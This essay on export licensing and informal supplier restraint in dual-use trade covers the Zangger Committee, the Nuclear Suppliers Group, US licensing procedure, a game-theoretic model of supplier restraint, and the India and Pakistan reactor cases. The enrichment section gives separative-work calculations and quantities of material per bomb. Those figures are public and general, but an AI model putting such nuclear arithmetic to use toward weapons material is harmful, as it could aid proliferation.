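# Export licences and informal restraint in dual-use technology transfers, from nuclear suppliers to advanced AI

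## What a licence does and what a restraint norm does

Governments use export controls to decide which foreign buyers may obtain dual-use technology, meaning goods, software and know-how that serve civilian industry but could also serve a weapons programme. These controls cover reactor parts, machine tools and rocket motors, and since 2022 they have also covered the chips that run advanced artificial intelligence. Governments limit the spread of such technology by requiring a licence for each transfer, and through a shared, often unwritten expectation among governments that certain transfers will not happen.

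A dual-use item is a good, piece of software or body of technical knowledge with both a civilian use and a weapons or military use. Lawyers have never agreed on a single test for dual use. Nuclear agreements separate peaceful from non-peaceful uses, while other arrangements separate civil from military ones. These distinctions differ because, for example, a reactor that powers a submarine is military, but the nuclear treaties do not forbid it. A supplier is a state, or a company under its jurisdiction, that can provide a controlled item. An export licence is a government's legally required permission for a specified transfer to a specified recipient. A restraint norm is a shared expectation among suppliers that none of them will make a certain kind of transfer, and no court or agency enforces it.

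### Non-binding between states, binding at home

Supplier groups combine the two methods. Their member states agree on guidelines and control lists without signing a treaty. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the best known of these groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as neither a treaty nor legally binding on its members, each of which applies the guidelines through its own export-control system. The guidelines are therefore an informal promise between governments, but they are law for each government's exporters, and a company that ignores them can be taken to court.

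The older Zangger Committee shows how the levels connect. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, parties may not provide equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissionable material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, apply to the material concerned. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree what it covered. According to the committee's own history, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members chose an informal status and agreed that their decisions would not be legally binding. They then exchanged notes, each of which amounted to a unilateral declaration that the sender would apply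 the common list of equipment through its domestic export law.

That makes three layers: a binding treaty with a vague phrase in it, a precise list with no status in international law, and national statutes with penalties. Scholars of international institutions call an agreement hard law when it is legally binding, its terms are precise and a third party such as a court has authority to interpret it. They call it soft law when one or more of these is weak. Governments often prefer soft law because they can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty and adjust it as they learn. The Zangger list is soft because it is not legally binding, although it is much more precise than the treaty it interprets. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, explain that hard and soft law can act as alternatives, complements or antagonists. Here they are clearly complements, because the list needs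 the treaty to give it something to interpret and national law to make exporters obey it.

### One application, step by step

An American company that makes pressure transducers might receive an order for fifty from a factory in a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Chip factories use these gauges to measure gas at very low pressures, and plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges need them too. Deadlines and the ministry that signs vary by country, but licensing officials in most supplier states ask much the same questions.

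The company first classifies its product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses most American dual-use exports, publishes a control list on which each entry has a code and, usually, a technical threshold. The entry for transducers depends on the material around the sensing element and the accuracy of the reading. If a gauge doesn't meet the threshold, the entry doesn't cover it, and the company can ship it to most buyers without applying for a licence. Companies classify their own products, though they may ask BIS for a ruling. If a company wrongly decides that the entry doesn't cover its product, the later checks don't happen, because no official sees the order.

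The exporter then checks the destination. Each entry on the control list carries a reason for control, in this case nuclear non-proliferation, and a chart shows which destinations need a licence for that reason. The same gauge can go to Germany without a licence but need one to go to the factory that placed this order.

Then the company has to find out who will hold the gauges and what for. It checks the buyer and any middlemen against government lists of barred or suspect parties and obtains a statement of end use. BIS publishes warning signs for this step, such as a buyer that turns down the installation and training customers normally want, gives a freight forwarder as the final address, or orders something that does not fit its line of business.

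The application goes to BIS, which circulates it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives those departments thirty days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case can go up through a series of interagency committees, in principle as far as the President, and the whole process is supposed to end within ninety days. The reviewers can add information the company could not know, such as whether fifty gauges is a sensible number for a factory of that size, or who really owns it.

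An approval usually comes with conditions, such as barring the buyer from re-exporting the gauges or moving them to another site, or requiring the exporter to report on delivery. If the reviewers lean towards refusal, BIS first sends the company a notice explaining why it intends to refuse, and the company has twenty days to answer. A refusal can also matter in other countries, because members of some supplier groups send each other confidential denial notifications when they refuse a licence.

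After delivery, the company must keep its records for five years, and American officials may visit the factory to check that the gauges are at the location listed in the application. This is the weakest stage because visits depend on the host government's cooperation, officials check only a small share of shipments, and finding that gauges are missing does not show where they went.

Regulations set a licensing policy for each class of item and destination, and this policy determines where officials start when they review an application. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption for or against approval. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. A presumption of denial is the licensing policy closest to a restraint norm, because it tells the government's own exporters, and any foreign supplier who reads the rule, that the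 government expects to approve almost no applications, though it keeps the legal power to approve them.

A buyer can get around a control list by ordering a gauge just below the threshold. Catch-all controls partly close this gap by requiring a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or the government has told it of one. American rules count awareness of a high probability of such a use as knowledge, so a company can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. The European Union's main catch-all clause is in Article 4 of its 2021 dual-use regulation, and a member state that imposes a licence requirement on an unlisted item must inform the other members and the European Commission.

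The American government can also send a single company an is-informed letter, notifying it that it needs a licence for specified transfers. The requirement takes effect on receipt, without a public rule or a period for comment, so the government can act quickly. But a competitor who received no letter may go on selling, and other governments may not learn of the control until somebody publishes it.

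Finally, technology can leave a country without a shipment. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if the release happens in the United States. An engineer may therefore need a licence to show a visiting foreign colleague the production drawings for the transducer. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose, and published information generally falls outside the rules.

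### Restraint that is tacit, declared or written

A licensing system reaches only the exporters under one government's jurisdiction. If the factory can buy equivalent gauges from another country, an American refusal means that the American company loses a sale and the factory is delayed by a few weeks. Whether the refusal does anything more depends on what the other suppliers do, and there governments can rely only on one another's restraint. This restraint can be tacit, declared by one state alone, or written down in a non-binding text.

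Tacit restraint is restraint that nobody has stated. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) included tacit as well as explicit bargaining between adversaries. In *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, Schelling (1957) asked how parties who cannot or will not talk might still arrive at the same limit. He gave the examples of two people who lose each other in a large store and two parachutists who land apart with the same map and have to meet. Each must guess where the other expects to find him, and they succeed by choosing a place that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. Applied to exports, the argument implies that a tacit restraint norm has to be blunt. Suppliers might converge without discussion on selling no enrichment plants, but it is hard to see how they could do the same on selling only moderately good ones.

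Years without sales do not prove that a restraint norm exists. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, warns against treating every shared expectation as cooperation. If each supplier would have refused the sale whatever the others did, their restraint is predictable, but none of them is relying on the others. A supplier cooperates when it gives something up because it expects the others to do the same, which leaves it open to betrayal. To show that a norm exists, one would need to know that a buyer had asked, that the sale was attractive, and that the supplier refused because it expected its rivals to refuse too. Such evidence is rare for tacit norms, almost by definition.

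Tacit terms are also vague. Lipson cites American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which exchange information but also spy on each other within limits that neither side acknowledges. When one of them oversteps, it is hard to tell whether it has broken the understanding or only cheated as much as usual.

A declaration by one state at least puts its commitment into words. The best example in Lipson's article comes from arms control, not trade. In March 1981 the US State Department announced that the United States would not undercut SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that it had never ratified, so long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Reagan administration always maintained that this policy was unilateral and voluntary. Yet it put considerable effort into accusing the Soviets of violating a treaty that was not in force, which makes sense only if it saw their conduct as the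 other half of a bargain. Lipson concludes that there was a tacit agreement. The episode also shows how weakly a declaration can bind a government. Officials argued over the policy for more than a year before the President confirmed the State Department's position, and neither Congress nor the courts had any duty to follow it. Similarly, when a government announces that it will not export a technology, other suppliers may match the announcement or make the sale themselves, and the next government may withdraw it.

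The supplier groups use written but non-binding agreements to restrain exports. Lipson finds four reasons why governments choose informal agreements over treaties: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to change the terms later, or to reach an agreement quickly. The third reason fits control lists particularly well. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Zangger Committee added detail on gas centrifuges in February 1984 to reflect a decade of technical development, made its largest expansion of the enrichment entries in April 1994, and revised the list again in November 2025. If the list had been part of the NPT, each change would have needed a treaty amendment.

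Lipson argues that the flexibility of informal agreements is also a weakness, because governments can abandon them as easily as they amend them. A communiqué agreed by a few officials also goes through no ratification debate, which would show how deep the support for the commitment is and gather officials and interest groups to defend it afterwards.

Lipson goes further and denies that treaties bind in any strong sense either. He calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" when applied to international affairs, because no court can compel performance or award damages. In his view, a treaty makes breaking a promise more damaging to a state because the state has publicly staked its reputation on keeping it. International lawyers would object, and Lipson himself says theirs is the dominant view. But if he is even roughly right, a treaty differs only in degree from a written restraint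 norm, while a licence requirement differs in kind from both because police and judges can enforce it.

### Why two suppliers might both refuse

Suppliers compete for a sale but also share an interest in nobody making it, and the two interests cannot be separated. Schelling (1980), in a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, recalls a distinguished scholar who had always supposed that conflict and common interest were separable, even though they could coexist. A small game with illustrative numbers shows how they are connected for suppliers.

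Two states can each supply the same item. The sale is worth 3 to a sole seller, or 1.5 to each if both sell. If one or both sell, each supplier loses 2 in security. A sole seller therefore ends with 3 − 2 = 1, and the supplier that held back ends with −2. If both sell, each gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. In the table, supplier A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
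| **A sells** | 1, −2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If the game is played only once, A does better by selling whether B restrains (1 against 0) or sells (−0.5 against −2). The same is true for B, so both sell and end at −0.5, when they could have had 0 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to restrain does not change it, since each side would gain by breaking the promise.

Repetition can alter it. Suppose the opportunity comes back every round, and each supplier restrains until the other sells, after which it sells for ever. The threat is credible because selling is the best reply to a rival who sells. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Steady restraint is worth 0. A government that breaks ranks gains 1 now and loses 0.5 in every later round, a stream worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint holds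 if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 2/3.

That is not demanding, because it corresponds to an interest rate of 50% per round, and most governments are more patient than that. A government that is short of hard currency or expects to lose power next year may not be.

Secrecy raises the bar. Say that sales come to light only after k rounds. A supplier who means to cheat will then sell in all k of them, collecting 1 each time, before the permanent loss of 0.5 begins. Its total is (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) − 0.5δᵏ/(1 − δ), and this is zero or less only if

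δᵏ ≥ 2/3.

For k = 1 the condition is the same as before. The discount factor must be at least about 0.82 for k = 2 and about 0.90 for k = 4. The highest tolerable interest rate therefore falls from 50% per round at k = 1 to roughly 11% at k = 4. Anything that shortens the delay makes restraint easier to sustain, even if it punishes nobody. Inspections shorten it, and so do licence records when governments share their contents.

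The result also depends on the security cost, c, which I have so far fixed at 2. If sales come to light at once, the general condition is δ ≥ (3 − c)/1.5. At c = 1.75 the threshold rises to 0.83. At 1.5 or below, no government has a reason to restrain, however patient it is, because open competition no longer hurts and the threat of it doesn't deter. Above 3, even a sole seller loses, so mutual restraint can hold in a single round. Mutual selling can hold there too, because once one supplier has sold, the damage is done and the other is better off with half the business than with none. As in the parachutists' problem, the outcome in that range depends on what each supplier expects of the other.

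Real suppliers, unlike those in the game, are unequal. If A borders the buyer and bears the loss of 2, while B is on another continent and bears a loss of only 1, B makes 0.5 a round when both sell. B therefore prefers open competition to mutual restraint, and A cannot deter it by threatening to sell as well. A has to offer B something outside the game, such as aid or market access, or threaten it with sanctions.

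New entrants are a worse problem. Suppose a third supplier, who has no part in the understanding, sells in every round. The original two then suffer the security cost whatever they do. They get −2 each if they hold back, and −1 each if they both sell and each take a third of the business. Their restraint no longer prevents any harm in the model, though in practice a second and a third source usually do some more. This helps explain why the Zangger Committee, which has grown from fifteen states to 39, opens its membership to potential as well as actual suppliers and urges treaty parties that supply nuclear items to consider joining. The payoffs leave out buyers, though Maletta and colleagues report that developing states regularly complain that supply controls infringe their right to peaceful technology.

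For the link between the two methods, the game's most important omission is the domestic exporter. The game has a state decide whether to sell or restrain, but in practice a company usually makes the sale. The company takes the 3 or the 1.5 and bears almost none of the security loss, so it will want to sell in every cell of the table. A government can therefore restrain only if it can stop its own firms, which takes a licence requirement backed by a large penalty. A company that expects a one-in-ten chance of getting caught will give up a sale worth 3 only if the punishment costs it more than 30.

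## Reactors and nuclear fuel: licences tied to inspections

A government that licenses the export of a reactor usually wants the sale to go ahead, on condition that the goods are open to inspection. Article III.2 of the NPT makes that condition a treaty obligation for exports of nuclear material (uranium, thorium and plutonium) and of the specially designed equipment discussed above.

The clause matters most for buyers outside the NPT. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty agrees to safeguards on all its nuclear material. A state outside it has no such obligation, so the supplier's condition may be the only reason inspectors can visit its reactor.

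### A list carried by identical letters

The Zangger Committee turned the clause into two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. Together they became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The equipment memorandum now ranges from reactors and fuel fabrication to plants for making heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. A buyer that is a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty must meet three conditions. It must not divert the material to nuclear explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on the supplied items, and may re-export them to another such state only if that state accepts safeguards too.

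The committee's own history does not explain why the members adopted these rules through unilateral declarations, but the circumstances suggest three reasons. Several of the fifteen states had not yet joined the NPT, so they could hardly sign an agreement interpreting it. A joint text might also have looked like an attempt by fifteen exporters to amend the treaty on their own. Finally, Article III.2 puts the duty on "each State Party", so a statement by each government about its own licensing law was enough.

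Each member needed to know that the others would tighten their rules at the same time, since the committee had set out to apply the clause "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Identical letters gave them this assurance. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, all but three members wrote to the Director General of the IAEA in the same words, and the agency published the letters on 3 September 1974. The members also agreed to send one another a confidential return every April, listing their exports or licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. In the supplier game, these returns shorten the delay before a rival notices a sale.

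The licence conditions left a large gap because the safeguards covered only the supplied item and the material that passed through it. A country could run an imported reactor under inspection and build a second, uninspected one beside it. It could also use the imported fuel to free its own uranium for weapons.

### London, from 1974 to 1978

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a history that draws on newly opened British archives, explains that CIRUS had no safeguards partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. The trigger list would have put safeguards on a similar reactor in 1974, but only if the seller followed the list. France, a major exporter, had refused to join the NPT and would not accept rules tied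 to it.

Sources disagree about when the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began. Maletta and colleagues date it to 1974, while the group's own account, the IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005), gives 1975. In 1974 India held its nuclear test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger discussed a suppliers' meeting with his planning staff on 31 July, and Washington drew up the invitation. In 1975 officials from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union met in London and agreed on most of a text. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a reference page from the American non-profit NTI, dates the first meeting to November 1975, but British files show officials preparing for a third meeting that September. The French government accepted the guidelines in late November.

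The participants tried to keep the talks secret, partly because they did not want to look like a cartel, but in October 1975 the *Financial Times* published a detailed account of the negotiations. A British official complained to his American counterparts that they could lose French cooperation because of the article. Secrecy also conflicted with licensing, because companies cannot comply with conditions they have never seen. The group decided in 1977 to publish the guidelines, and the IAEA circulated them in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments.

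Under the guidelines, suppliers were to obtain a formal assurance from the buyer's government that it would not use the goods for a nuclear explosive. The guidelines also called for physical protection against theft, safeguards on the supplied items and controls on passing them to third countries. Another clause urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

But the guidelines did not make sales conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted that condition, but France had ruled it out before the talks began. French officials regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want their exports to depend on it. They also wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee in which each ally could veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc. The British suggested a compromise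 they called "contamination", under which safeguards would extend to any facility that safeguarded material passed through. The Americans thought the French would dislike this almost as much as full-scope safeguards, and hoped to use it to steer them towards a middle position, but did not succeed.

### A group that stopped meeting

The full group met in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. Official accounts describe this as a period of inactivity during which the guidelines remained in place. Stewart goes further and argues that the suppliers created an incomplete regime in the 1970s and that a functional one emerged only in the 1990s.

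He gives two main reasons for the gap. France would not change its position on full-scope safeguards. Jimmy Carter's administration, which took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping the reprocessing of spent fuel and set up a separate international study of it. Joseph Nye, who was responsible for Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the safeguards question. French diplomats also worried about how further meetings would look to developing countries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union pushed for the group to continue.

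Stewart has strong evidence of what the group lacked. Between 1977 and 1991 its members had no regular meeting for sharing intelligence about suspicious buyers, no agreed list of dual-use goods and no procedure for telling each other about refusals. He also claims that a working group would probably have coordinated controls on the goods Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. That claim is counterfactual, and the French government, which blocked full-scope safeguards, might have blocked those controls too. Nuclear restraint continued while the group was dormant. In 1978 the United States made full-scope safeguards a legal condition of its exports, and other suppliers later adopted similar policies. The published guidelines also gave governments a common minimum to write into their licensing rules, although nobody met to improve them.

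The obstacles disappeared within about two years. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT party. France announced that it would join the treaty, and did so in August 1992. The suppliers had already agreed in Warsaw that April to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of significant new exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state.

As NTI explains, the text adopted the following year made two exceptions. A supplier could sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the transfer was essential for the safe operation of an existing facility under safeguards, and contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992 were exempt. For governments that joined the guidelines later, the cut-off was the date they joined. Both exceptions seemed reasonable at the time, because they helped to avoid unsafe reactors and broken contracts. But each supplier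 judged for itself whether an exception applied, and Russia was soon selling fuel to India on safety grounds.

In 1995 the NPT's parties endorsed the policy at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. The endorsement, which a Zangger Committee paper (2000) reproduces, calls for new supply arrangements to require both full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The policy, which a few dozen exporters had written for themselves, thus gained the political support of almost every state, including most of its critics.

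### Exporting one American reactor

Suppose an American company wants to sell a power reactor to a utility in a non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the NPT. The NSG guidelines set out the conditions the sale should meet, but the NSG has no licensing office and does not decide on individual exports, so the company will deal with several branches of its own government instead.

Before the reactor can be exported, the governments need a treaty-like agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The State Department negotiates it with help from the Energy Department. The partner must promise, among other things, to keep safeguards on everything supplied, not to use any of it for a nuclear explosive, and not to pass it on or reprocess the fuel without American consent. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also have full-scope safeguards, and if such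 a state tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the goods back. The President submits the agreement to Congress. If it meets all the statutory conditions, it takes effect after a review period unless Congress passes a resolution against it. If the President has exempted the partner from a condition, Congress must vote in favour. Maletta and colleagues count 25 of these agreements, covering 49 countries as well as the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy body.

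The agreement permits trade in general but does not authorise any particular sale. The company's engineers will probably need permission before anyone ships hardware, because a serious bid involves sharing design information. The Energy Department controls this kind of technology under rules known as Part 810, which give a general authorisation for many types of assistance to listed countries. For other destinations, the company has to apply, and the Secretary of Energy decides with the agreement of the State Department and after consulting other agencies. Article III.2 of the NPT does not mention technology, so these controls rest only on the NSG guidelines and American law.

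The reactor needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that also licenses reactors inside the United States. The commission asks the State Department for the executive branch's opinion. It then checks the application against criteria that largely repeat the terms of the section 123 agreement, and it must find that the export would not harm American defence and security. Outsiders can ask for a hearing. Fuel needs a separate licence, and ordinary industrial parts may need one from the Commerce Department.

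Before the agencies approve the export, the State Department obtains written assurances from the buyer's government, because a utility cannot commit its country to accept inspectors or refrain from making nuclear explosives. The NSG guidelines ask for these assurances even when the buyer's country is a member of the group. Delays in exchanging them have been common enough that in 2016 members endorsed a paper on processing them more efficiently.

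The buyer makes binding commitments to the US government and the IAEA, and the seller faces criminal penalties under American law, but the suppliers' promises to one another are unenforceable. American law is stricter than the suppliers' guidelines in some respects, such as the right to demand the goods back, but it allows political exceptions. In 1980 the NRC voted unanimously against sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station because India did not have full-scope safeguards. President Carter, who had signed the law requiring those safeguards, used his power under it to override the commission. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate allowed it by two votes.

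### India's waiver

India never joined the NPT and has kept part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most of the reactor market. The United States set out to change this in a joint statement with India in July 2005. It needed the other suppliers to agree because the NSG works by consensus and India also wanted to buy from Russia and France.

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a policy statement that lifted the full-scope safeguards requirement for India alone. Members could sell India trigger-list items for use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, provided the sales met the group's other guidelines. India could keep its military facilities closed to inspectors. Members would report approved transfers to the group and consult regularly.

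The statement listed steps India had taken or promised in return. India would separate its civilian and military facilities and place the civilian ones under safeguards, sign an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access, and strengthen its export controls in line with the NSG guidelines. It would also support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and work towards a treaty banning the production of material for weapons. India's separation plan listed fourteen of twenty-two power reactors as civilian, eight of which had not been under safeguards before.

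A meeting in August 2008 ended without consensus after a group of smaller states, among them Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, asked for stronger terms. They wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again, an explicit ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and periodic reviews. American officials, up to the President, lobbied the objecting governments directly. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed India's moratorium on testing. This gave the objectors a commitment to cite, and they dropped their objections the next day. Under the final text, members can call a meeting if India tests, but trade does not stop automatically, and each member decides for itself whether to stop selling.

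The countries with the most to sell supported the waiver, while the last objectors included three that build no reactors. A norm of restraint is easiest to defend for countries that give up nothing by keeping it, but this norm depended on the restraint of the major suppliers.

Supporters could fairly argue that the old rule had not kept India from acquiring weapons and was unlikely to make it disarm. The waiver brought more of India's reactors under inspection and gave it a reason to follow the guidelines as an exporter. But the suppliers had told every other country that nuclear trade required full-scope safeguards, and in 1995 the NPT's parties had endorsed that requirement, along with a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. India obtained the trade without meeting these conditions. States that had given up the option of a weapon in exchange for access could reasonably ask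 what they had gained by doing so, since India now had access and had kept its weapons.

The process at least respected the group's authority, since the United States asked for permission and the other members imposed some conditions. India has since tried to join the group, but the group decides by consensus, and China led the opposition at the 2016 and 2017 plenary meetings. In 2019, China insisted that India would have to sign the NPT first. Pakistan applied for membership in May 2016.

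### China's reactors in Pakistan

China did not ask for a waiver before selling reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. It had agreed in 1991 to build a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and had contracted for a second by the time it joined the NSG in 2004. The exception for earlier contracts allowed both. The relevant date is China's entry into the NSG, although NTI dates the exempt contracts to before the group was established.

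The dispute began in 2010, when plans for a third and fourth reactor at Chashma became public. China maintained that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. American officials replied that China had not listed the reactors among its continuing commitments when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so they needed an exemption like India's. China went ahead, and then agreed to build two much larger reactors near Karachi, which came into service in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024. All of these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, though Pakistan's military programme is not.

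A framework agreement can last for decades, so it is hard to prove that no pre-2004 document mentions further reactors. But the defence becomes less convincing with each sale. The Karachi reactors use a design that did not exist in 2004. The cut-off date no longer excludes anything if a general promise of cooperation can cover any plant the parties think of later.

The other members could do little about it. The NSG has no procedure for ruling on what its own guidelines mean, and because it works by consensus, China could block a finding against itself. American courts had no jurisdiction, since no American exporter was involved. The sale had a national licence, but licensing offered no protection because the Chinese government issued the licence and wanted the sale.

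The Indian waiver changed the rule openly, for one country, by a method that all the members accepted. China's reactor sales to Pakistan left the text alone but established that a powerful member could interpret it as it liked. For a norm without a court, the second exception seems more damaging, because suppliers can adapt more easily to a known exception than to a rule whose meaning each member decides. The waiver did not cause China's sales, which began long before it, but it probably made them easier to defend. After 2008 it was difficult for the United States to object on principle to selling reactors to a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and Pakistan could argue that it was asking only for what its rival had received.

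The rule still has force, but it now does more to keep states inside the safeguards system than to bring in those that stayed out. Almost every other state already has full-scope safeguards, and one that ended them would risk losing access to fuel, spare parts and new reactors. That threat is still credible for a country that lacks a market like India's or an ally like Pakistan's.

### The buyers' objection

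Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits its parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Many developing countries regard the suppliers' conditions as a breach of that commitment, because a group that most of them do not belong to has added restrictions beyond those they accepted in the treaty.

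The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly developing states, calls limits on peaceful transfers discriminatory and wants rules that all states negotiate together. Critics have described the NSG as a cartel. The group replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply or coordinating marketing, and that its members make licensing decisions separately. This answers the economic charge well, since members compete hard for reactor contracts. Most are also major importers and have to give the same assurances as everyone else. The reply is weaker against the political charge that sellers write conditions for buyers who have no vote. Members saw this problem early and in November 1975 discussed bringing in developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but took no decision.

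The legal dispute is about how Article IV relates to the rest of the treaty. States must exercise the right it recognises in conformity with the bans on acquiring and spreading nuclear weapons. The United States concludes that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer would serve those aims. France has argued that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items, while conceding that the rules for those might be too strict. The Non-Aligned states answer that the treaty requires only full-scope safeguards of them, and that once they have accepted these, a supplier has no right to add conditions. The two sides are therefore closer on the 1992 rule than their language suggests. They disagree mainly over additional demands, such as the wider inspections of the additional protocol, and over refusals to supply states that say they have complied.

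China, itself an NSG member, took the complaint to the UN General Assembly. Its resolution on peaceful uses passed in 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. A second passed in 2022 by 94 to 53, with 28 abstentions, and a third in 2024 by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The number of votes against stayed at 53, so the added support came from abstainers and from states that had not voted. Maletta and colleagues report that several states and commentators see American controls on semiconductors as the real target. That may explain China's motives better than those of the other supporters. NSG members Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted for all three resolutions, and Brazil moved from abstention in 2022 to support in 2024, shortly after chairing the group.

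As the votes grew, the demands became milder. The 2022 text said that supplier groups should be open to participation by all states. The 2024 text called only for them to be transparent and inclusive, in line with their mandates, though it condemned unilateral restrictions more sharply.

Suppliers argue that predictable conditions make nuclear trade possible. A government will license a reactor more readily if it knows that the reactor will be inspected and that a rival supplier cannot win the order by waiving inspections. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The NSG says that few NPT parties have been refused listed items, but it publishes no figures. EU governments refused 813 dual-use licences in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of the value of the EU's exports to the rest of the world, but that figure covers every kind of dual-use item and excludes orders that companies never pursued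 because they expected a refusal. Maletta and colleagues also cite research in which states that adopt export controls trade more in high-technology goods, but countries may adopt controls because they already trade in such goods or plan to. Studies of why civilian nuclear programmes fail give the suppliers some support, since they tend to attribute the failures to domestic politics, cost and reactor accidents rather than export controls.

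The treaty's review conferences have not resolved the dispute. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document because of other disputes, over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East in 2015 and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022. At the 2022 conference, the chair of the committee on safeguards and export controls repeated the 1995 language on full-scope safeguards in her report and did not mention the Indian exception. The Zangger Committee's members sent the 2026 Review Conference a paper defending their understandings in much the same terms as before. Review conferences can only recommend changes to the suppliers' conditions. Changing the NSG guidelines requires the consent of all 48 members, so China can block a new condition but cannot remove an old one on its own.

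## Enrichment and reprocessing: restraint from 1976 to the US-Saudi agreement of 2026

A reactor under inspection gives other countries time to react if its owner decides to build a bomb, because the owner must still produce weapons-usable material from the fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce that material. Suppliers sell reactors to almost any buyer that accepts the conditions, but for more than thirty years they relied on a general promise to restrict transfers of these two technologies.

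Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Most power reactors need fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, weapons designers want about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. They give each kilogram of uranium a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)], where x is the fraction of uranium-235. The work equals the total value of the product and the waste minus the value of the uranium fed in. If the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, producing one kilogram at 90 per cent takes about 193 units. About 137 of these are needed to reach 5 per cent, and only about 18 remain after 20 per cent. Reactor fuel at 5 per cent has therefore already had about 70 per cent of the work needed to make weapons material, and uranium at 20 per cent has had about 90 per cent.

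An enrichment plant that fuels one large power reactor does around 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing that much takes about 5,400 SWU. If the operators rearranged the centrifuges, the same plant could make enough for about eighteen bombs a year.

Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent fuel. A large reactor discharges about 200 kg of plutonium a year, and the IAEA's figure for one bomb is 8 kg. Intense radiation from the spent fuel makes the plutonium very hard to steal or use until reprocessing separates it.

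### Korea, Pakistan and Brazil

In the mid-1970s French and West German companies offered to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, which gave them an advantage over American rivals. South Korea agreed in 1975 to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from the French firm SGN. American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger loans for a power reactor and, more seriously, the military alliance. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also pressed it to cancel. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

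Pakistan had signed for a larger plant from the same company in October 1974. The IAEA would have inspected it, so the sale complied with the rules at the time. On a visit in August 1976, Henry Kissinger offered combat aircraft if Pakistan dropped the plant and warned that Congress would cut off aid if it did not. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto refused. France later proposed changing the design so that the plant would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan rejected the change, and France withdrew in 1978. By then SGN had handed over much of the design.

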